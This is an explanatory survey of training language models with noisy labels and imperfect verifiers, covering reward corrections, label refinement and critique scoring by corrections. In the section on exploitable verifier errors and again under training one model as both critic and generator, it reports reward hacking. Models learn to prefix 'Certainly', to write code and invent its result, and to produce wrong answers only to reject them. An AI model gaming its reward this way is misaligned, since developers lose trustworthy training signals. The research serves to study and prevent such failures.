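Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce the recorded answer and inactive if it can't. With an inactive label, every output gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With an active label, training rewards the mistake and penalises correct outputs in the same group. The distinction is one of degree, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability. If a model produces the recorded wrong answer 1% of the time, that answer appears in about 8% of groups of eight outputs,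 rising to 57% if the model produces it 10% of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of label. The inactive labels were text the model was very unlikely to write, and the active labels were wrong answers it had just given. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Share of wrong labels | Average accuracy, inactive labels | Average accuracy, active labels |
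|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% of labels wrong, the model trained on inactive labels kept much of its gain, while the one trained on active labels ended up worse than before training. With 30% to 70% wrong, results for the two kinds of label differed by less than two points. The active labels were harsher than real wrong labels because they changed to match the model's latest mistakes, whereas a recorded answer stays the same.

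The random numbers that Zhu and Kang used as labels did the most harm, even though they look like inactive labels, probably because the model sometimes matched one by chance. In a group of 16, a single accepted output has an advantage of +3.87, so a chance match would strongly reinforce arbitrary reasoning. The text that Yang and colleagues used made such matches very unlikely.

Even labels that match a model's mistakes don't always stop it from improving. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels replaced. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, got worse once 50% were replaced. Different baselines explain some of the contrast with Zhu and Kang, since a model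 can improve on its starting point and still do worse than one trained with correct labels. Rahman and colleagues also used only problems that the model had already solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it was always capable of the correct reasoning.

On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. Its written steps also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's did. After Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved it even with 70% of the labels wrong. Tolerance therefore depends heavily on what a model can do before reinforcement learning. A noise level that is safe for Qwen on mathematics may not be safe for another model or subject.

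### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

When errors are systematic, J can change during training as the model learns to avoid or trigger them. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true answer. The models began at about 20% accuracy and reached roughly 90% with a perfect verifier. They then added systematic errors to the verifier, one at a time.

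| Verifier's error | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers with a certain formatting mark | To avoid the mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" and then reason mostly correctly | Accuracy stalls |
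| Accepts any output containing "python" | To write code and invent its result | Accuracy collapses |

According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect verifier. A model can avoid a false negative by writing its correct answer differently, and it then learns normally. A false positive lets the model earn the reward more easily than by solving the problem.

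Whether a false positive causes a stall or a collapse depends on how often the model already writes the rewarded text and whether those outputs tend to be correct. Egashira and colleagues measure the second factor by averaging the true advantage of all outputs that contain the text. When the text is common, accuracy collapses if it appears mostly in wrong answers and stalls if it appears mostly in right ones. Rare text that appears mostly in wrong answers usually disappears before it does damage.

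The verifier's initial error rate does not reliably predict how well the trained model will perform. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the true answer, it made fewer false positives at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. But the trained model was worse, apparently because it learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The faulty airline reference has the features that lead to collapse, at least on boundary questions. Models readily write `> 10`, which is always wrong for "at least 10". Egashira and colleagues used only arithmetic and artificial errors, so collapse in the airline case remains a prediction.

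False negatives can do lasting harm too. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which ordinary formatting errors lowered the final score from 54.46 to 51.82.

Natural false positives have seemed less harmful in code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stated its hypotheses in advance and tested the prediction of Rad and colleagues on test suites that let some wrong programs pass. The suites still separated correct programs from wrong ones on average, so J was positive, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat or fell in three families of models. However, close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on a few tasks that the researchers could identify before training. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by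 8.37 points and the held-out score by 0.20.

### Correcting rewards with known error rates

If a developer knows a verifier's two error rates, simple arithmetic can cancel the errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

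$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate is 0.3, so J is 0.6. An accepted output then scores (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one scores (0 − 0.1)/0.6 = −0.17. The verifier accepts 70% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so their average scores are

$$\text{correct: } 0.7 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times (-0.17) \approx 1$$

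$$\text{wrong: } 0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.17) \approx 0$$

These are the averages a perfect verifier would give. Individual outputs still get the wrong score, and 30% of the correct ones get −0.17.

Developers using GRPO have to apply this correction after rewards are normalised within the group, because normalisation would cancel a correction to the raw rewards. Egashira and colleagues describe the result as effectively a change in the learning rate, which makes sense because the formula widens the gap between accepted and rejected outputs without reordering them. This scaling makes up for slow learning but also magnifies random error. With a J of 0.1, the gap and the random error both grow tenfold.

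The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. When that rate is 0.3, the correction gives each accepted output a weight of 0.3 and each rejected output a weight of −0.7. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for a correct output and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 for a wrong one. Training therefore pushes wrong outputs down and, on average, does not push correct ones in either direction, so the share of correct outputs rises. The false-positive rate changes the strength of the push but not its direction, as long as J is positive.

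Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the artificial false negatives depended on format. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than an uncorrected rule-based reward. These methods still need some checking, because the developer estimates the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model.

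El Mansouri and colleagues apply a similar correction to trained reward models after estimating the error rates from a set of outputs with known labels. One reward model in their study accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its J was 0.59. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. In a test with artificial noise, a small Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. Removing errors can't explain that result, so some of the benefit probably comes from other effects of the correction, such as larger training steps.

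Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on answers that matched the model's own mistakes. With half the answers wrong, it did not reliably beat plain GRPO, even though they supplied the true error rate. Four other variants of GRPO also failed to gain more than two points on every benchmark. On the original BIRD examples, models trained with the correction stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected examples, and one did significantly worse than it did with plain GRPO.

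### Why average rates cannot rescue a mislabelled question

Suppose a developer applies the backward correction to a dataset that includes the airline question, and one airline has exactly ten flights. The verifier's average error rates are 0.1 and 0.3, as before. The correct query scores −0.17 because it disagrees with the faulty reference, while the `> 10` query scores 1.5, so the correction increases the wrong query's lead from 1 to 1.67.

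The average rates don't describe this question. Its false-negative rate is 1, and if 80% of the model's wrong queries use `> 10`, its false-positive rate is 0.8 and its J is −0.8. With those numbers, the same formula gives

$$\text{accepted: } \frac{1 - 0.8}{-0.8} = -0.25, \qquad \text{rejected: } \frac{0 - 0.8}{-0.8} = 1$$

The correct query now scores 1 and the `> 10` query scores −0.25. But a developer who knows these rates already knows that the reference is wrong and can correct it. Correcting the reference would also work better, because the statistical correction also gives a score of 1 to the other 20% of wrong queries, which the verifier rejects.

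El Mansouri and colleagues let error rates vary between questions in their theory, but their convergence result assumes that J is positive for every question. A wrong label that the model can reproduce breaks this assumption, even if the average J is high. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 300 of the 500 with a boundary phrase have wrong labels. If J is 1 for every correct label and −0.8 for every wrong one, it averages 0.95 over the dataset but −0.08 over the 500 boundary questions. Training on those questions therefore slightly favours the misreading, unless the model learns the right reading elsewhere.

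The estimate of the error rates can hide the problem too. If a developer measures the verifier against the same faulty references, the verifier appears to make no mistakes on the airline question, so both estimated rates there are zero, J is 1 and the formula changes nothing. The outputs used to estimate the rates need labels that someone has checked separately.

### Letting the model revise its labels

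Yang and colleagues decide for each question whether to replace its label, rather than using average rates. Their method, online label refinement, relies on a pattern they saw early in training, when accuracy rose at a similar pace on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. What the model learned from the correct labels carried over to the wrongly labelled questions. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind.

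The method records the model's most common answer to each question on every pass over the data, along with the share of outputs that give it. After several passes, that answer replaces the label if it meets two conditions:

- Its share has been rising, with a slope above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.05 per pass worked best in most of the tests.
- It is also the answer that has been most common over the earlier passes.

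The base-3 subtraction whose correct answer is 1202 could be wrongly labelled 1212. If 1202 is the model's most common answer on five passes, appearing in three, four, four, five and six of eight outputs, the slope of its share is 0.0875 per pass. This is above the threshold, so 1202 becomes the label. If 1202 had appeared in seven of eight outputs on every pass, the slope would be zero and the wrong label would remain, even though the model was more certain of the right answer.

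When half the labels were wrong and active, more than 90% of the replacement labels were correct. Dropping either condition lowered selection accuracy by about 20 points.

| Share of wrong labels | Active, plain GRPO | Active, with refinement | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.2% | 44.0% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 41.9% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
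| 70% | 35.0% | 37.2% | 36.8% | 38.9% |
| 90% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 36.2% | 37.4% |

Refinement raised the average in every row, by uneven amounts. With active labels it did better at 50% noise than at 30%, so differences of a few points may be chance. At 90% noise it only brought the model back to about its starting accuracy of 24.8%. In a larger test of 4,000 problems with half the labels wrong, refinement added 3.6 points with active labels and 5.6 with inactive ones.

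Older methods for noisy labels did worse in the same setting. One common approach keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels more easily. With half the labels wrong and active, it cut accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the outputs in a group got the same reward, so this method selects the questions the model learns least from. Dropping the labels and rewarding agreement with the majority answer gave 36.9% accuracy, five points below refinement.

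The theory behind refinement assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the label. This is reasonable for a capable model and scattered clerical errors, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake as the annotator. A model that usually writes `> 10` for "at least 10" will not produce a majority for `>= 10`, so the faulty airline reference stays uncorrected. Refinement can also damage a correct label. If someone has already changed the reference to `>= 10` but the model writes `> 10` more and more consistently, both conditions are met and the method restores the old mistake.

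## Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

A critique usually recommends a change, which provides another way to check the airline question, where statistical correction can't help. If a model makes the change and the new output works, that is evidence for the critique, regardless of how the old output was labelled.

As a training method, this takes four steps:

1. The critic reads a question and an output, and writes a critique.
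2. A generator, the model that writes the outputs, follows the critique and produces a revised output, called a correction.
3. A program or another model tests the correction.
4. The critique gets a high score if the correction passes and a low one if it fails.

A critique that finds the boundary error in the `count(*) > 10` query earns nothing from verdict matching as a result, but it can earn 1 under correction scoring. The generator changes the condition to `>= 10`, and a test runs the new query on a small database with known right answers and one airline with exactly ten flights. The critique gets 1 because the new query returns that airline. A critique that approves the original query gets 0, because the generator has no reason to change the query and it still omits the airline.

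In the earlier group of six sound critiques and two approving ones, correction scoring reverses the signs of the advantages, so each sound critique gets +0.58 and each approving one gets −1.73. This scoring works only if the test is correct, because the `>= 10` query would fail a test that used the faulty reference.

### What a matching verdict misses

Even with correct labels, verdict matching rewards some flawed critiques. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to 100 competition problems and asked graduate students to judge the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis, for example one that missed the real error. About a third of the critiques that verdict matching would have rewarded were therefore poor.

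The students' judgments are less useful for critiques with wrong verdicts. The students called such a critique low-quality only if its analysis contradicted its verdict, so a critique that consistently supported its wrong verdict counted as high-quality.

### CTRL

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used correction scoring to train a critic for competitive programming. Their method, CTRL, maximises

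$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)], \qquad c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'), \quad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y'$ is the first program, $c$ is the critique and $y$ is the revised program. $R(y)$ is 1 if the revised program passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. Training changes the critic $Q_\theta$ and keeps the generator $\pi$ fixed. The formula contains no label for the critique or for the first program.

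The critic and the generator both start as the 32-billion-parameter coding model Qwen2.5-Coder. Xie and colleagues took a set of 26,443 programming problems and removed malformed tests and other faulty items, which left 18,820 problems for training.

An untrained model's critiques rarely lead to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have little to reward. CTRL therefore begins with ordinary fine-tuning. A sandbox runs the first program, and the result determines a hint.

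| Result of the first program | Hint given to the model that writes the critique |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | The program is correct, so brief positive feedback is enough |
| Fails every test | Recommend starting again |
| Fails some tests | The input, the expected output and the actual output |
| Crashes | The code and the error message |

The model writes a critique using the hint but must not mention the hint. Xie and colleagues then remove the hints and fine-tune the critic on the critiques, so it learns to write as if it had seen the test results.

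The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic writes eight critiques of each first program, the generator revises the program once for each critique, and the unit tests supply the rewards. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward. The network's predictions were too unstable to use, probably because a critique succeeds or fails as a whole, so the reward doesn't show which parts mattered.

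The critic was evaluated on CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, where it no longer had test results to work from.

| Source of feedback | Programs that pass | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| CTRL after fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL, one revision | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
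| CTRL, two revisions | 14.18% | 7.27% | 0.97% |
| CTRL, three revisions | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, five revisions | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |

After one revision, the trained critic does as well as an untrained critic that can see which tests failed. Fine-tuning, the first stage of training, did not by itself raise the pass rate above the untrained critic's, but it produced most of the improvement in judging whether programs were correct. The critic's F1 score for these verdicts, averaged over right and wrong programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 after fine-tuning and to 69.1 after the second stage, which did not reward verdicts.

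The reward also had the side effect of making more programs run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, this happened to 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL's help, compared with 10.5% of first attempts. More programs passed overall, but anyone who cares about speed would need a test that measures it.

### Why broken outputs count too

The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems, so the pass rate after revision is the starting rate plus the repairs minus the breakages. Compared with the untrained critic, fine-tuning increased repairs by half, but it added almost as many breakages as repairs. With the fine-tuned critic, revision broke 38% of the programs that were initially correct (3.03 of 7.88 percentage points). Reinforcement learning cut this to 11%.

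Let $a$ be the share of outputs that start out right, $f$ the share of wrong outputs that revision fixes and $b$ the share of right outputs that it breaks. The share that is right afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Revision raises the pass rate only if $(1-a)f$ is greater than $ab$. A weak generator produces few correct programs, so even a critic that often breaks them can raise the pass rate. Breakages matter more as the generator improves, because more of its programs are already correct.

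MBPP+, a set of easier programming problems, is a good example because Qwen2.5-Coder solves 77.83% of them without help. With GPT-4o as the critic, revision fixed 3.81% of the programs and broke 4.18%, so the pass rate fell slightly. With CTRL's critic, revision fixed 2.43% and broke 1.43%, so the pass rate rose to 78.84%. Counting only the repairs would rank GPT-4o higher, even though its critiques had lowered the pass rate to 74.60% after five rounds.

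If $f$ and $b$ stayed the same from round to round, the share of right outputs would approach $f/(f+b)$, whatever the starting point. Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic with $f$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.1, which gives a limit of 75%, and a weak one with $f$ = 0.15 and $b$ = 0.3, which gives 33%. Real gains fade sooner than constant rates would imply, probably because the easiest repairs come first and leave harder problems for later rounds. At the rates from CTRL's first revision on CodeContests, the pass rate would be 17.8% after three rounds and 22.0% after five, but the observed pass rates were 15.15% and 16.24%.

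A reward may need to distinguish breakages from ordinary failures. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond well to criticism of their answers to science questions. The criticism came from templates that challenged the answer, supported it or neutrally asked for a check, so the models could not tell from its tone whether the answer was right. The reward depends on the answers before and after the criticism. The last two columns compare the advantages in a group of four that contains one case of each kind.

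| Before and after | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +1.0 | +1.15 | +1 |
| Right, then right | +0.6 | +0.63 | +1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | −0.1 | −0.30 | −1 |
| Right, then wrong | −1.0 | −1.48 | −1 |

With this reward, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, though a separate model that tidied up the final answers may have contributed to the gain. Xu, Zhou and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer brought little improvement.

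The four weights would make no difference in CTRL. All eight critiques in a CTRL group are about the same first program. If that program is wrong, the possible outcomes are a repair or a failure to repair, and if it is right, they are a breakage or a program left intact. Either way there are only two possible rewards, and GRPO's normalisation cancels out their sizes. CTRL therefore penalises breakages without a special term, provided the training data include enough programs that are correct to begin with.

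### RealCritic's closed-loop test

RealCritic applies the same idea to evaluation. It contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, about half of them correct. The model critiques each solution and writes a correction, and its score is the share of corrections with the correct final answer. A model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues call this a closed loop because they score a critique by the correction it produces.

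| Model | Correcting other models' solutions | Answering directly | After critiquing its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.6% | 59.3% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.0% | 58.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 58.7% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.8% | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

All six models improved the mixed set of solutions on average. But Qwen2.5-72B scored only 26.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so far fewer answers were right after its corrections than before. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

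Five of the six models also did worse after reviewing their own answers. The exception, o1-mini, may have improved partly because its first attempt scored so low. It first scored only 68.1% on ARC, an easier science test, while the other models scored 87% to 94%. Something other than reasoning, such as the format of its answers, probably lost it marks that it recovered on the second attempt.

The same model writes both the critique and the correction, so it could ignore the critique and solve the problem afresh. To discourage this, the prompt instructs the model to keep the original steps up to the first error. Human reviewers checked 100 responses and found that 98% followed the required procedure. A model can still reach a correct solution after a poor critique, so the score is a better measure of how useful the whole response is than of how sound the critique's reasoning is.

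### SCRIT

A developer can also use corrections to choose training data. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCRIT, a method in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes critiques, checks the corrections they produce and is then trained on the critiques whose corrections pass.

The researchers collected 665,000 solutions to mathematics problems from seven models, half of them right according to the recorded answers. Qwen often approved wrong steps when it critiqued these solutions directly, so the researchers also gave it a reference solution to the same problem that reached the recorded answer. Qwen worked out the main ideas, then critiqued each step of the solution being critiqued and wrote a correction. It then judged the correction without seeing the reference solution, and the critique passed if Qwen found no errors.

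About 342,000 critiques, or 51.4%, passed. The pass rate was 91.8% for primary-school problems but only 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the filter left relatively few examples of difficult reasoning. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of the critiques, again split evenly between right and wrong solutions, and removed the reference solutions from the input.

| Solutions to critique and correct | Before training | After training |
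|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| The model's own | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The model also got better at locating errors, with its average F1 on two benchmarks rising from 37.8 to 45.0. The gain on its own solutions is small. In RealCritic, the same model scored 64.0% when it answered directly, so even after training it might do better without reviewing its work. That comparison is rough because the two papers report slightly different scores for the untrained model.

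SCRIT's data contain the kind of error that this method should catch. A human check of 100 recorded answers found about 85% right. When a recorded answer is wrong, a sound solution is labelled wrong and the reference solution is itself mistaken. Because the final check doesn't use the reference, it could reject a "correction" that changes a right answer to match a wrong one. But the check uses Qwen as a direct critic, the role in which it often approved flawed work. This may be why removing the check in an experiment with 10,000 training examples hurt results only modestly, lowering average correction accuracy from 56.8% to 56.0% and F1 from 40.2 to 37.2.

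### Adding corrections to the verdict reward

Instead of replacing the verdict reward, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, added a correction score to it. In a first-order rollout, a model writes several answers to one question. In a second-order rollout, it writes several critiques of one answer. For each critique, the model then writes $n$ revised answers, of which $k$ are right:

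$$\text{reward} = 0.7 \times [\text{verdict matches the label}] + w \times \frac{k}{n}$$

The weight $w$ is 0.1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0.7 if it is "wrong". Yang, Wang and colleagues do not explain these values, but a plausible reason is that revisions reveal little about a critique that approves a right answer, because they will mostly be right too. When a critique rejects a wrong answer, the revisions are more likely to succeed if the critique identified the real error.

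They call the extra term denoising, because it gives a lower reward to critiques that reach the right verdict with a bad argument. A larger $n$ would measure this more accurately, but they used $n$ = 1 to limit computation. With this term, Qwen2.5-7B became better at both solving mathematics problems and judging solutions to them. The paper shows the gain only in plots, so its size is hard to compare with other results.

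Suppose three critics assess the `> 10` query, and the generator writes eight revisions after each critique. A sound test accepts `>= 10` and rejects `> 10`.

| Critique | Right revisions | Reward if the label is "wrong" (true) | Reward if the label is "correct" (false) | Correction score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", and finds the boundary error | 7 of 8 | 0.70 + 0.61 = 1.31 | 0 + 0.61 = 0.61 | 0.88 |
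| "Wrong", but blames the join | 2 of 8 | 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88 | 0 + 0.18 = 0.18 | 0.25 |
| "Correct" | 1 of 8 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71 | 0.13 |

When the label is correct, the combined reward works as intended. The critique that identifies the error gets a higher reward than the one that attributes it to the join, although both give the same verdict.

When the label is false, the approving critique still scores higher. The sound critique can get at most 0.70, even if all eight revisions are right, and an approving critique always gets at least that. The extra term narrows the gap from 0.70 to 0.10, but this may not help. If a GRPO group contains only sound and approving critiques with these rewards, normalisation cancels this narrowing, and the sound critiques get the same penalty as before. A developer who doubts the label therefore has to replace the verdict reward with the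 correction score.

The weights can also encourage a critic to reject right answers. Suppose the generator ignores a mistaken rejection seven times out of eight and keeps its right answer. The critic then gets a reward of 0.61 for the rejection, compared with at most 0.80 for approving the answer. Without the extra term, the rewards would be 0 and 0.70. Suppose also that revision corrects a wrong answer half the time after a rejection and a tenth of the time after an approval. Rejecting an answer then has the higher average reward unless the answer is at least 85% likely to be right. In the experiments, accuracy on an equal mix of right and wrong answers still improved, but a developer who uses this reward should measure accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.

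### Whether to train the generator

Keeping the generator fixed makes it easier to attribute a change in scores to the critic, and the developer doesn't need access to the generator's parameters. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) kept an agent fixed and trained a critic to advise it partway through a task. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the agent's success rate rose from 21.6% to 46.9%, compared with 29.1% when the advice came from Kimi K3, a much larger model without special training.

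The same critic also helped three generators it had not trained with, by 9 to 13 points. Transfer is less reliable when the task changes as well as the generator. On a set of web-search questions, the critic lowered a larger model's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. CTRL's critic also transferred unevenly. It raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, but on LiveCodeBench it helped GPT-4o less than the untrained critic did.

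A critic's score depends on whether the generator can use its advice. A sound critique gets a low score if the generator can't carry it out, just as a sound step does in Monte Carlo labelling if the model can't finish the problem. GRPO offsets some of this by comparing critiques of the same output, but a group in which every revision fails gives the critic no training signal. The critic may also need to change as the generator improves. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) recommends training the two in turn, so that the advice stays within the generator's ability but still pushes it to improve.

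Training one model as both critic and generator is riskier. When Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the critiques, the model learned to write wrong answers and then reject them, which earned an easy reward. Using a fixed set of answers prevented this. Rewarding right answers as well as good critiques also prevented it, and newly generated answers then worked better than fixed ones.

A developer who wants to improve both the generator and the critic can train the generator first. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a generator until its success rate stopped improving, at 49.7%, then froze it and trained a critic to advise it, which raised the success rate to 63.6%. They warn that on short tasks without tools, a critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the generator what to write.

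### How many revisions to sample

Scoring a critique by a single revision is noisy. Suppose one critique leads to a correct revision 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. With one revision each, the better critique scores higher only 48% of the time and ties 44% of the time. With eight revisions each, it scores higher 93% of the time.

In training, this noise averages out over many examples, and both CTRL and Polezhaev and colleagues' critic learned from a single revision per critique. An auditor settling one disputed critique has no other examples to average over, so eight revisions would be a more sensible minimum there.

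For a fixed number of corrections, it may be better to sample more critiques with fewer corrections each. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained one model to solve mathematics problems, critique its solutions and correct them. They rewarded each critique with the share of its corrections that were right, minus a penalty if simple rules detected an invented claim. Sixteen critiques with four corrections each gave Qwen2.5-7B an average accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 78.3% for four critiques with sixteen corrections each. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, the difference was less than a percentage point.

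When Bao and colleagues increased sampling from one critique with one correction to four critiques with eight corrections each, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 50.3% to 60.4%, but each training step generated 33 times as many tokens. For code, every correction also needs a test run.

### Whether to train on the score or filter with it

SCRIT uses its check only as a filter, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. A developer can generate and check one critique and correction per solution before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning requires new critiques and corrections throughout training. SCRIT's fine-tuning took several hours on 32 A100 GPUs.

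| Method | Generator | Samples for each output | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL (Xie and colleagues) | Fixed | 8 critiques, 1 revision each | Reinforcement learning |
| Advisor for agents (Polezhaev and colleagues) | Fixed | 16 critiques, 1 continuation each | Reinforcement learning |
| Self-critique (Bao and colleagues) | Trained with the critic | Up to 16 critiques, up to 16 corrections each | Reinforcement learning |
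| SCRIT (Tang and colleagues) | Same model as the critic | 1 critique with its correction | Filtering, then fine-tuning |

The extra work can improve accuracy. When Bao and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on filtered examples, average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.5% for DeepSeek-Math-7B and from 78.4% to 72.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Filtering does less harm than reinforcement learning, however, when the test is unreliable. If a faulty test rejects the correction from a sound critique, filtering only leaves that critique out of the training data. Reinforcement learning gives the critique a negative advantage if another in its group passes, which trains the critic not to write it. A developer who hasn't audited the tests could therefore start with filtering and read a sample of the rejected critiques before using the tests as a reward.

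## Choosing a check that does not depend on the suspect label

Scoring a critique by its correction helps only if the test of the correction is sound. Most developers already have a test that runs the corrected query and the reference query and compares the rows. In the airline case, this test repeats the label's error, because the corrected query returns different rows from the faulty reference whenever the database has an airline with exactly ten flights. The correct critique is then penalised twice, once because its verdict disagrees with the label and again because its correction disagrees with the query behind the label. A critique that approves `> 10` passes both checks.

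The sound critique therefore gets the same penalty as under verdict matching. An auditor could also count the two failures as separate evidence against the critique, although both come from one annotator's mistake. Looking for a second reference doesn't help here either, because Zeng and colleagues point out that Spider also contains the question "Which airlines have at least 10 flights?" with the same faulty query.

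### A database that settles the airline case

A developer can settle the dispute by ignoring the reference and working from the question, which asks for airlines with at least 10 flights. The developer builds a small test database with three airlines that have 9, 10 and 11 flights. Before running anything, the developer writes down that the result should have two rows, one for each airline with 10 or more flights.

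| Airline | Flights | Required by the question | Corrected query (`>= 10`) | Reference query (`> 10`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | No | No | No |
| B | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rows returned | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The corrected query returns both required rows and the reference query returns only one, so the critique is credible, unlike the label. This assumes that "at least 10" includes ten, which hardly anyone would dispute.

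Airline B distinguishes the two queries, and airlines A and C catch bad corrections. Without A, a query that lists every airline would pass, and without C, a query with the condition `= 10` would pass.

The test covers little besides the boundary. For example, both queries group flights by the airline's name, so they would count two airlines with the same name and six flights each as one airline with twelve. The test database has no such pair. This omission doesn't matter for this dispute, but passing the test doesn't show that the corrected query is right on every database.

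### What each kind of check depends on

Every check depends on something, and the developer's task is to find one that is unlikely to share the label's mistake.

| Check | What its verdict depends on | How it could fail in the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Test written from the question | Someone's reading of the question | The tester also thinks that "at least 10" excludes ten |
| Input that separates two candidates | A wide enough search, then someone's reading of the question | The search stops at nine flights |
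| Property test | A property that is true and that the error violates | The `> 10` query has the property too |
| Comparison with independent solutions | Solvers that don't share an error | Most solvers write `> 10` |
| Formal proof | A formal statement that matches the question | The statement says "more than ten" |

The three-airline database is a **test written from the question**. In *SWT-Bench* (2024), a test reproduces a reported software fault if it fails on the original code and passes once the fix is in place. The airline test meets this definition because `> 10` fails and `>= 10` passes. But a tester who misread the question would expect one row, and then `> 10` would pass and `>= 10` would fail. The test is safer if the person who writes the expected answer has seen neither the label nor the critique.

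Zeng and colleagues found that 4.4% of one system's queries on Spider's development set returned the same result as the reference but had a different meaning. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which two queries return different results. It represents each cell of a small database as an unknown, writes both queries as logical constraints on the unknowns, and adds the constraint that the results differ. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. For example, if one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`, the solver finds a table with one row, whose `id` is 2.

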